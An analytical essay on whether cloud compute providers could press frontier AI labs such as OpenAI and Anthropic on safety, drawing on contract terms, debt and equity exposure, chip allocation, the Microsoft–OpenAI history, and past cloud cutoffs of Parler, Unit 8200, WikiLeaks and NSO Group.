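EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* reports that Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein sees little near-term contract risk for the large cloud companies. He thinks companies that mainly rent out compute could be more exposed if the bottlenecks ease, because they rely on expensive borrowing and need to keep their machines leased.

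Suppose two providers, one a specialist and the other rich, each earn $300 million a month from a lab and then cut it off. The specialist earns $1 billion a month in total and spends $500 million on running costs and $400 million on loan payments. Without the lab, it loses $200 million a month. If it has $600 million in cash, it runs out of money unless it finds a new tenant within three months. The rich provider loses the same rent but still makes a profit, though a somewhat lower one.

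If the specialist is in debt, losing the rent can make default likely. *K* then includes the possible loss of the whole company, and few managers would take that risk over a disagreement about safety testing. Debt does not change the amount of rent lost, since the specialist has to make the loan payments either way.

Musk has made the same point about SpaceX's competitors. According to 杨, he claims that debt markets have almost closed to companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and predicts that few of the more than 200 specialist providers will survive. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with them and has income from rockets and the Starlink satellite service. According to a headline from the same news site, 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), Musk said SpaceX had itself completed $40 billion of debt financing for chips.

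Share prices suggest that investors are nervous about this dependence. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had expected about $70 billion. The difference came largely from how people had counted sales through cloud partners. CoreWeave's shares still fell 8% that day and Oracle's 6%, according to Cape Fear Advisors, who caution that the timing does not prove the report caused the falls. An announcement that a provider was cutting off a frontier lab would be much worse news for its shareholders.

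The claim that relying on a few labs for revenue makes providers timid fits a specialist provider with heavy debts and a few large customers, especially when chips are plentiful. It fits Microsoft, Amazon and Google less well, since they could afford to lose the revenue from one lab, though they have other reasons to want to keep the lab as a customer.

### Competing for the largest accounts

A provider can lose business by making a safety demand, even if it never cuts off a customer. Between November 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic signed or enlarged major deals with Microsoft, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and Nscale. If one of them had asked for the right to inspect Anthropic's safety tests, Anthropic could have accepted or placed that part of its order with a company that made no such request. If Anthropic had ordered elsewhere, the provider would have lost the new contract while still collecting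 its existing rent.

CoreWeave's revenue rose by $2.3 billion in a year, and about 90% of the increase came from existing customers. A company growing this way risks losing future orders as well as current ones if it offends a large customer. The loss of future orders is hard to see in the accounts but may matter more than the cost of an eviction.

In 2025, CoreWeave got 67% of its revenue from one customer and badly needed other large ones. This may help explain why it gave up the right to end its contract with OpenAI over misuse in order to get OpenAI's orders. It is not publicly known whether CoreWeave asked for stronger rights and failed to get them.

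Competition would be less of an obstacle if every provider made the same demand, because the lab couldn't take its order elsewhere. A law could require this. Providers would find it harder to do on their own, since each could win business by dropping the condition, and an agreement among competitors might violate antitrust law. During a shortage, a provider can be choosier about its tenants. But to get a safety term it has to give up something else, perhaps a higher price or a longer lease, and its shareholders are unlikely to approve of the trade.

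### Providers as shareholders and lenders

The large cloud providers also own part of the labs they would be policing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) quotes Amazon's report of a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, primarily from its Anthropic shares. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average less than that, at $11 billion a year. The gain is on paper and could reverse, but it suggests that Anthropic's value matters to Amazon at least as much as the rent does.

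Amazon's stake in Anthropic may not exceed 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in June, so the stake could have been worth up to roughly $116 billion. If a cutoff reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon could lose as much as $11.6 billion on its shares, or about another year of minimum payments. Amazon would bear this loss even if it re-let every machine the same day, so SpaceX's argument about redeployment would not help Amazon much.

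Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic's suppliers are among both its shareholders and its lenders. Forlini reports potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest, which accumulates instead of being paid regularly in cash. Broadcom therefore has to wait for much of its money, which gives it a reason to want Anthropic to keep selling its models for years.

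Equity could also make a provider more careful. If an untested model caused a disaster, Anthropic's shares would probably collapse, and a large shareholder would want to prevent that. If skipping a test created a 1% chance of halving the value of a $116 billion stake, the expected loss would be $580 million. That would justify a serious conversation with the lab's management, but not a cutoff expected to cost $11.6 billion. Such a shareholder would rather persuade than threaten, and would have no financial reason to consider harm to other people unless it also reduced the value of its shares.

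Google's funding of Anthropic shows that an investor can attach conditions to money a lab wants. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets. A lab trying to meet those targets would have one more reason not to delay a release. A similar clause could have made the money depend on an outside safety test.

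## How scarce chips are shared out, and what providers got in return

When chips are scarce, a provider can put pressure on a lab without cutting it off. It does this through allocation, which means deciding which customers or internal teams get chips and when. It can deliver the lab's machines late, serve its own products first, or ask for something extra before supplying more.

### Who gets the chips first

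Frontier labs mostly reserve compute well ahead of time. As Sean explains, a lab pays only as the provider hands over the capacity, so a reservation is more like a place in a queue than a set of machines. Suppose a lab reserves 100,000 chips for January, but the provider has only 60,000 working by then. The lab pays for 60,000 and has to delay the work it planned for the rest. It may have a right to cancel the undelivered part, but in a shortage, cancelling doesn't help it get the chips.

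Some delays start with the provider's suppliers and lenders. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of the commitments in Anthropic's early November filing either carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as the supplier raising money or finding a building. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a specialist provider, ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027, so these conditions threaten its later growth more than its supply next year.

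Providers with their own AI products must also choose between those products and their tenants. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2026 that the company runs its machines as "one pool" and allocates them to the "highest-value opportunities" (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft put the capacity its engineers freed that quarter into Foundry, its service for building applications on AI models. A year earlier it had favoured its Copilot assistant and security products, according to a summary by the investment blog The Fifth Person. Outsiders cannot easily check how much capacity labs get. Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted in July that officials gave no new figure for how capacity was divided between Microsoft's own services and its biggest customers, such as OpenAI.

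Nadella said in October that selling a lot of capacity to four such buyers was "not a business as far as I'm concerned". Microsoft might sell them some if the price was right, but would otherwise wait and build up its business with ordinary companies. He was openly saying that Microsoft could do without a frontier lab's next order.

Amazon and Google were short of capacity too. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in February 2026 that Amazon was earning money from AI capacity as fast as it could install it, and Google's Sundar Pichai expected supply to stay tight all year. SpaceX, by contrast, has lately favoured its tenants over its own projects. Udinmwen reports that Musk told engineers that wasting chips was a firing offence, and that he sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine while Anthropic and Google paid billions for capacity.

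Before clouds can share out Nvidia's newest chips, Nvidia decides which clouds receive them first. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to data centres that were not ready. Even so, Larry Ellison of Oracle said later that year that he and Musk had spent a dinner begging Huang for chips. Nvidia has also backed particular clouds. It owns part of CoreWeave and agreed in 2025 to buy its unsold capacity, which makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow and expand. Nvidia's support gives labs more places to rent, which weakens any one cloud's hold on them. Google and Amazon depend less on Nvidia because they design their own chips, which Anthropic uses.

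A threat to deliver chips late is more believable than a threat to cut a lab off because it is milder, but the provider can easily deny that a delay is deliberate. A lab whose chips arrive two months late may not know whether its provider is punishing it or waiting for electrical transformers, and it will change its conduct only if someone tells it what it could have done to get the chips on time.

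### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft had the strongest position any outside provider has held over a frontier lab. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it invested $1 billion in the lab in 2019, and remained so when it invested a reported $10 billion more in 2023. OpenAI could not take its training runs elsewhere without Microsoft's agreement.

Microsoft did not supply as much computing power as OpenAI wanted. In October 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI employees complained about the shortage, and that some said Microsoft would be to blame if another lab reached human-level AI first. Microsoft had already made an exception to the exclusive arrangement in June 2024, when it let OpenAI use Oracle's data centres in a deal that the Times put at roughly $10 billion.

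In January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced Microsoft's exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal. When OpenAI wanted more machines, it could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to supply them. techyes' *Microsoft is letting OpenAI get its own AI compute now* quotes Microsoft as also approving OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, "primarily for research and training of models".

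That right lasted nine months. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company and needed Microsoft's approval, as techyes' *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* recounts. Microsoft (2025) described the resulting deal that October. The companies revised their agreement again in April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider.

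| Date | What changed | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft becomes exclusive cloud provider | $1 billion and large training clusters | All of OpenAI's cloud business, and a leading role in selling its technology |
| January 2023 | Larger investment, exclusivity continues | Reportedly $10 billion, much of it in computing | A deeper financial stake and continued exclusivity |
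| June 2024 | Exception for Oracle | Extra capacity | Relief from building all of it |
| January 2025 | Right of first refusal on new capacity | Freedom to buy whatever Microsoft declined | First claim on new orders, with no duty to accept them |
| October 2025 | Right of first refusal ends | Free choice of supplier and approval for its restructuring | A stake of roughly 27%, $250 billion of new cloud orders, and rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 |
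| April 2026 | Exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models ends | Sales through any cloud, and a cap on what it pays Microsoft | No more revenue share to pay OpenAI, and payments from OpenAI until 2030 |

Microsoft gave up control over OpenAI's supply of compute, partly because of the chip shortage, but kept a large claim on OpenAI's money. An exclusive supplier that cannot meet its customer's demand has to let the customer buy elsewhere or let its own investment in that customer fall behind competitors.

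Chips also explain less of the 2025 bargain than its size suggests. Microsoft's power that autumn came largely from its ability to block or delay OpenAI's restructuring. By April 2026 the dispute was over who could sell the finished models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes an exchange in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell them and stopped paying OpenAI a share of the resale revenue.

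### November 2023

The strongest case of a compute provider influencing a lab came while Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive supplier. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

Investors and staff spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. When that failed, Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research group at Microsoft, which would give them "the resources needed for their success". More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured the signers there were jobs for everyone. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman had a deal to return, and three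 of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

Microsoft plainly helped to bring this about, but it had several kinds of power at once.

**Staff loyalty** was probably the most important factor. A lab that loses nine-tenths of its employees cannot carry on, whoever owns its machines. The employees had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have made many of them rich.

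Because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, the new group might not have had to start from scratch. Nadella said in an interview that week, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." He was trying to reassure customers, but OpenAI's directors could also have taken this to mean that Microsoft was able to carry on without OpenAI.

Microsoft's money and compute are hard to separate. The weekend after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, and that a significant part of it was cloud computing rather than cash. Charles Duhigg, who followed Microsoft's executives for the New Yorker, wrote that one of their plans was to use the money they still held as leverage to get Altman reinstated and the board changed.

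Compute mattered most because it gave the staff somewhere to go. Many companies could hire a few hundred researchers, and Salesforce offered to, but very few also had a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. If the staff had founded a new company, they would have had to raise billions of dollars and then wait for chips. Microsoft's offer made it believable that they would leave within days, so the board had to respond.

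The staff could probably have forced the board to give in without Microsoft, though it would have taken longer and more of them would have lost their nerve. Microsoft could hardly have succeeded alone, because it needed people to train models with its chips and licence. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to switch off the machines OpenAI was already using.

The episode is also some evidence against the hope that a provider will make a lab more careful. OpenAI's directors had a duty to put its charitable mission ahead of its investors, and Microsoft helped reverse their decision to dismiss Sam Altman. However, it was not clearly a safety decision, since a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Microsoft afterwards obtained a non-voting observer's seat on the new board,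 which it gave up the following July.

### Anthropic runs short

Anthropic ran short of compute in early 2026 even though it had several suppliers. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, which caused "difficulties with compute".

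Anthropic rationed its customers' usage. Its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) offered most individual and team users double their normal allowance from 13 to 28 March, but only outside the busiest hours of the working day. Moving customers to quieter hours lets the same chips serve more of them. Anthropic also reduced what some paying subscribers could do at peak times with Claude Code, its programming tool. In April it acknowledged that consumer growth had harmed reliability and performance.

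It was signing supply deals throughout these weeks, but most of the new capacity was a long way off:

- Google Cloud (2026) announced on 6 April that Anthropic would get several gigawatts of computing on Google's chips, starting in 2027.
- Amazon agreed later that month to supply up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt of it by the end of 2026.
- SpaceX agreed on 6 May to supply more than 300 megawatts within the month.

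The SpaceX deal led to higher limits for customers that spring. Anthropic announced the deal and the new limits together, less than eight weeks after the March promotion began. The limits took effect the same day and included an end to the peak-hour reductions.

Anthropic was lucky in its supplier, because few providers have 220,000 spare chips and even fewer want to rent them out within a month. SpaceX had a finished cluster that it was struggling to use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the site had ageing network equipment and a mixture of chip types, and that SpaceX had delays linking it to its other campuses. Axios adds that SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and wanted revenue from idle machines.

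Getting compute quickly was also expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's statement that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under long contracts. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48 to 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, an increase worth about $1.7 billion over the quarter. Some of that increase may have other causes, and efficiency gains probably hid part of the premium for short-term compute.

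### What losing a provider would cost Anthropic

These figures allow a rough estimate of *L*, the lab's loss from a cutoff in the bargaining test. Suppose Anthropic lost all of its short-term compute at once:

loss = (*s* × *R* − *P*) × *t* + *M*

Here *R* is monthly revenue, *s* the share of sales it loses, *P* the monthly rent it no longer pays, *t* the months it needs to find replacements and *M* the cost of moving the work.

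In the third quarter, *R* was about $5.65 billion and *P* was about $1.67 billion. The short-term machines accounted for half of Anthropic's compute spending but cost more per unit, so if the premium was 50%, they supplied about 40% of its capacity. I assume that sales fall by the same 40%. For *M*, I use $4 billion, the middle of the range that PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, gives for an emergency move away from SpaceX.

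| Time to replace the capacity | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $4.6 billion |
| 3 months | $5.8 billion |
| 6 months | $7.6 billion |

The loss grows slowly with time because Anthropic stops paying unusually high rent. Anthropic could reduce the loss further by pausing research and using its remaining chips to serve customers. If sales fell by only 20%, a three-month gap would cost $2.4 billion, though Anthropic's next model would arrive later.

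Other costs could be larger. If customers who brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue stayed away for a year, it would lose about another $2.8 billion after savings on compute. A 5% fall in its June valuation of $965 billion would cost shareholders $48 billion, although that figure partly double-counts the same losses. PitchBook's estimate also dates from when the SpaceX lease was much smaller, so *M* is probably too low for the full lease.

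If a cutoff would cost Anthropic even the modest figure of $5.8 billion, a provider willing to carry one out would have considerable power. Anthropic should accept a demand that costs it $300 million if refusing would raise the chance of a cutoff by more than about 5 percentage points. However, advance notice weakens the threat by giving Anthropic time to find replacement machines. In the spring, Anthropic went from visible rationing to a signed deal in under eight weeks and expected the machines within another month. If it could replace lost machines as quickly, it would just finish within the 90 days' notice in its SpaceX leases. Its main cost would then be the move, unless no other provider had a cluster to spare.

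### What scarcity bought

Providers have used their position to get many things from labs. Supplying scarce chips was seldom the only reason they could do so, since they were usually also supplying scarce money.

| Concession | Example | How far a chip shortage explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price | Anthropic's short-term compute | Almost entirely |
| Exclusivity | OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft from 2019 | Partly; OpenAI also needed cash |
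| Larger orders | OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft | Partly; it also needed consent to restructure |
| Equity | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI; Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic | Partly; the investors paid for their stakes |
| Revenue share | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft until 2030 | Weakly; they date from the investment |
| Product access | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models; access to Claude for Amazon's own developers | Partly |
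| A safety commitment | None known | – |

Amazon also kept its status as Anthropic's primary training and cloud provider in the April deal, although by then Anthropic was buying heavily from others.

Broadcom supplies Google's chips to Anthropic. According to a Broadcom filing reported by Verdict, Anthropic's use of its expanded capacity depends on its "continued commercial performance". A supplier can evidently make compute conditional on a lab's conduct, but this condition, like Google's revenue targets, rewards the lab for selling more.

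A few terms and episodes come close to a concession on safety. According to Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude Code rate limits after deal with SpaceX*, Musk spent time with senior Anthropic staff before SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to the company. He wanted to learn how they made sure that Claude was "good for humanity", and said he was impressed. This resembles what advocates of renting hope for, a provider that asks about safety before it signs. But nobody has reported that Anthropic changed anything as a result. SpaceX also badly wanted a tenant, and Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic" only three months earlier.

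The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI contains more safety language, giving Microsoft rights to models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". That phrase qualifies Microsoft's rights but places no condition on OpenAI's supply of chips. The agreement also required independent experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, but the claim mattered because it would have ended some of Microsoft's commercial rights. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* notes that the companies reaffirmed the AGI process in February 2026. Two months later, they made OpenAI's revenue payments independent of its technical progress.

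One clause in the same agreement does concern releases, allowing OpenAI to publish the weights of models that "meet requisite capability criteria". The companies have not published the criteria. If the criteria set a ceiling on capability, they could keep OpenAI from giving away a dangerous model. They could also protect Microsoft from free competition with a product it sells, which is the more likely purpose because Microsoft held exclusive rights at the time.

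The joint Deployment Safety Board is the only arrangement with an explicit safety purpose, and Microsoft is not known to have made the supply of chips depend on the board's decisions. Most of the contracts are secret, so a provider could have won a safety concession privately. But both sides would have had good reason to publicise one. Their announcements cover gigawatts, licences and revenue shares in some detail, and a lab that had agreed to outside testing in return for chips could have presented this to regulators and the public as a sign of good faith.

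## When cloud companies did cut customers off

No frontier lab has publicly promised anything about safety in return for chips, but cloud companies have cut off other customers because they objected to what those customers were doing. These cases show when a provider is willing to carry out a threat.

### Routine suspensions and disputed ones

Most suspensions are for routine reasons: the customer used a stolen credit card, stopped paying, appeared on a sanctions list or spread malware. Keeping such a customer would make the provider lose money or break the law, so it gives up very little by closing the account. The claim that a cloud provider can restrain a frontier lab depends on a harder decision, to turn away a lawful, paying customer because of its behavior.

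Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), can respond almost automatically to evidence of child sexual abuse images, according to a January 2021 Bloomberg report on TechCentral. Its legal and security teams handle more complicated complaints. Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, always took part in decisions to drop a customer. A person familiar with earlier cases said AWS did not drop customers often.

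AWS relies mainly on customers and the public to report abuse. When it suspends a customer, it justifies the decision with publicly visible material, such as screenshots of a website, rather than the customer's private data on its servers. That works well against a website full of threats, but a lab that skipped a safety test would leave no such public evidence.

### Parler and Amazon

Parler was a social network that attracted many supporters of Donald Trump and removed very few posts. It had rented its servers from AWS since June 2018. By January 2021 it claimed 15 million accounts and was paying AWS more than $300,000 a month, according to BuzzFeed News.

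Amazon complained privately to Parler for weeks before cutting it off. Axios' *Amazon says violent posts prompted Parler shutdown* (2021) cites a court filing that says Amazon wrote to Parler on 17 November 2020 with two examples of violent posts and asked what Parler was doing about them. Over the next seven weeks Amazon sent more than 100 examples, including threats against members of Congress. Parler took some of them down, though not always quickly.

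Parler does not seem to have believed that it might lose its servers. Its chief executive, John Matze, told the court that Amazon's messages had led Parler's managers to think AWS wanted to expand their contract, which would have made any warning from AWS less frightening. In the bargaining test's terms, he put *p*, the chance of a cutoff, close to zero.

On 6 January 2021, Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol. Twitter and Facebook banned Trump two days later, and new users rushed to Parler, which fell behind on reviewing about 26,000 posts that it admitted might encourage violence. Amazon employees publicly called for AWS to drop the site, and some complained to management. Apple and Google removed Parler's app from their stores.

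Amazon told Parler on 9 January that it would suspend the company's account. Parler had proposed using volunteers to find violent posts, and Amazon replied that this would not work fast enough. It suspended the account on the night of 10 January, but promised to preserve Parler's data and help it move elsewhere.

#### Why the judge refused to restore service

Parler sued the next morning and asked for an injunction to put it back online while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. Her *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021) rejects each of Parler's main arguments.

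Parler relied most heavily on a clause that gave either party 30 days to fix a material breach. But the next clause let AWS terminate immediately if it had the right to suspend the customer, and AWS could suspend any customer it found in breach. Parler did not deny that some of its users' posts broke Amazon's acceptable use policy, so the 30-day clause did not protect it.

Parler also accused Amazon of conspiring with Twitter to destroy a competitor, pointing out that Amazon had not suspended Twitter despite similar posts there. Rothstein found no evidence of a conspiracy, and accepted an Amazon executive's sworn statement that AWS did not yet host Twitter's main feed and so could not have suspended it.

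Parler said the suspension threatened it with extinction. Rothstein accepted that this harm might be irreparable but did not decide whether it was, and she noted that Parler had admitted money could compensate for much of it. She also thought that forcing Amazon to host violent posts just after the riot would harm the public interest. She ruled only on the request for an injunction, so Parler could still pursue its claims.

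A court is therefore unlikely to help a customer that has signed a cloud company's standard terms. OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument against CoreWeave, because their contract does not allow CoreWeave to suspend service over misuse.

#### Five weeks offline

Matze predicted that Parler might be down for a week, but it was down longer because other hosts did not want the site. Parler said it had approached six possible providers and that Amazon's decision had scared them all off (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). A Russian-owned security service helped Parler put up a very basic page.

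Parler returned on 15 February, about five weeks after the suspension. Its new host was SkySilk, a small cloud provider that Data Center Dynamics traced to a data centre in Los Angeles. SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021) notes that users' older posts were missing.

Parler struggled to find a willing host, although many companies had enough servers for a website. By contrast, several companies would gladly host a frontier lab such as Anthropic, but very few could supply a comparable cluster within five weeks.

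The Parler case shows that Amazon will cut off a lawful business completely, publicly and at short notice, but not that it would accept a large loss to do so. Parler's bill was about $3.6 million a year. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, roughly 3,000 times as much, and Amazon also owns part of Anthropic.

Amazon also had strong reasons to drop Parler. The legal scholar Eric Goldman argues in his blog post *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* that Amazon would have faced attacks from politicians and the public if it had kept hosting Parler. It also faced some risk of federal prosecution, because the law that usually shields internet companies from liability for users' posts does not cover federal crimes. With so little rent at stake, *G* was plainly larger than *K*.

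### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, similar to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit had built a system to collect and replay the calls of the whole population of Gaza and the West Bank. The Guardian traced the project to a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

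Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once, after earlier press reports and complaints from staff. It interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and hired an outside firm, and in May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The Guardian's new report made senior executives wonder whether some employees in Israel had concealed information from that review, according to a Guardian article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The staff who know most about a customer are often the ones who manage its account, and they may not want to lose the customer.

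Employees had been protesting for months. The protesters' campaign group, No Azure for Apartheid, wanted Microsoft to end all its business with the Israeli military. In May 2025 a software engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference, and Microsoft fired him. In August protesters entered the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (2025) reported that by late September Microsoft had fired at least five people in connection with the protests.

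On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft and the lawyers used the company's own accounts, internal documents and messages, which showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. They did not look at the phone recordings or anything else the ministry had stored.

Those records supported parts of the Guardian's account. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Smith (2025) told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including ones for cloud storage and AI services. He thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

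The review shows how a provider can police a customer without reading its data. Journalists described what the customer was doing, and the provider checked their account against its own bills and emails. The same method might work for some accusations against a frontier lab. If a former employee revealed an undeclared training run, the lab's compute provider could compare the story with its usage records.

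#### What Microsoft left running

A cloud customer can split its account into many subscriptions with separate services, so a provider can close some without affecting the rest. Microsoft closed specified subscriptions used by one unit of Israel's defence ministry. It continued to sell the ministry software, cloud computing and AI services such as translation, and to help protect Israel from cyberattacks. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid complained that the "vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the military was intact.

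This kept the cost to Microsoft low. The company has not published what Unit 8200 paid, but the Guardian's sources put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. Storing that much would cost roughly $160,000 a month at a typical list price of two cents per gigabyte. AI services and computing would have added to the bill, but Microsoft now takes in about $31 billion a month.

The decision still carried risk for Microsoft, which has important development centres in Israel. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* calls it the first open sanction on Israel over the war by a major US technology company. But keeping the archive was also risky. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reports that Microsoft feared lawsuits and fines in Europe, where the data was. The risk of a narrow cutoff was small enough for the provider to go through with it, as with the threat to slow a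 lab's service in the earlier example.

#### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first article, without waiting for the lawyers, according to a later Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on AWS. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's questions.

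While Microsoft investigated carefully, its customer had about seven weeks to leave. Acting on the day of publication would have been more effective, but Microsoft would have been punishing a customer on the word of anonymous sources. Parler, by contrast, received private complaints for seven weeks and then a day's notice.

A 2026 court case casts doubt on the account that the unit got everything out. The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reports on the US prosecution of a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. A representative of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told the FBI that in September 2025 Microsoft blocked the services that held the original recordings of the man's calls, and Israeli authorities lost access to them. Israel had given the FBI copies of six of the recordings. The originals may have belonged to a different collection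 from the one the Guardian described, or the unit may have missed some files. Either way, the cutoff apparently deprived Israeli agencies of recordings they wanted and still could not replace a year later.

#### The 2026 follow-up

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel and several other executives left suddenly. Ynet attributes the departures to a review by a team from abroad of whether the Israeli branch had been honest with headquarters about its work for the defence ministry. Ynet also found that Microsoft had not extended the block to the rest of the military.

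Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published that summer, leaves the September 2025 findings unchanged and lists five reforms. For example, Microsoft is tightening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, and employees can now report concerns about a customer anonymously. The Decoder points out that nobody examined the contents of the military's data.

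These reforms could help Microsoft notice misuse sooner, including misuse by an AI lab. An engineer who suspected a lab of breaking Microsoft's policies would have somewhere to report it, though Microsoft would still need a contractual right to act.

### WikiLeaks and NSO Group

In late November 2010, WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables and moved its website to AWS after attackers overloaded its previous host. On Tuesday 30 November, staff of the Senate's homeland security committee contacted Amazon to ask why it was hosting the site. Amazon had stopped hosting it by Wednesday morning. Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the committee, praised the decision in *Amazon Severs Ties with WikiLeaks*, a committee press release, and urged other companies to follow.

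In a statement that Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reproduces, Amazon denied that the government or the attacks on the site had prompted it to stop hosting WikiLeaks. It said WikiLeaks had broken several of its terms of service, and argued in particular that WikiLeaks had no rights to the documents. The denial is hard to test because WikiLeaks may well have broken the terms, but Amazon also dropped it within about a day of the call from the Senate.

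WikiLeaks lost very little when Amazon stopped hosting it. PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) describes a morning of spotty service, after which WikiLeaks announced that it was spending its money in Europe instead. The payment companies that stopped handling its donations that December were harder to replace.

If the call did cause the cutoff, a senator's staff got what they wanted from a cloud company without a court order or a new law. A frontier lab with a contract like the one between OpenAI and CoreWeave has more protection.

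Amazon's dealings with NSO Group are less clear. NSO is an Israeli company that sells Pegasus, software that lets governments spy on people's phones. On 18 July 2021, Amnesty International published evidence that Pegasus had been sending information from an infected phone through CloudFront, an Amazon service that delivers data over the internet. The next day, Amazon announced that it had shut down the accounts involved (Cox, 2021, *Amazon shuts down infrastructure linked to NSO Group following Pegasus project findings*). It said it had acted quickly once it learned of the activity.

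But Amnesty had told Amazon about its findings in May, according to The Wire. Amazon may have closed the accounts then and kept quiet, or it may have waited two months until the story was public. Amazon did not give a date in its statement. The case is also borderline between a routine and a disputed suspension, because Amazon could treat it as a simple matter of malware. Some of NSO's other hosts continued to serve it after Amazon acted, as Data Center Dynamics noted.

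### What the cases have in common

| Customer and provider | Trigger | Days from publicity to action | Customer's size relative to provider | How much the provider cut | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, Amazon (2010) | Leaked US cables; call from Senate staff | About 3 from the first cables, 1 from the call | Tiny | All hosting | Less than a day |
| Parler, Amazon (2021) | Violent posts; attack on the Capitol | 4 from the attack | Tiny: over $300,000 a month | All hosting | About 5 weeks |
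| NSO Group, Amazon (2021) | Amnesty's report on Pegasus | 1 at most; perhaps before publication | Probably tiny; spending unknown | Accounts linked to Pegasus | Unknown; it had other hosts |
| Unit 8200, Microsoft (2025) | Guardian report on phone surveillance | 50 | Tiny: storage perhaps $160,000 a month | Some storage and AI services | Data reportedly moved beforehand; some recordings still inaccessible in 2026 |

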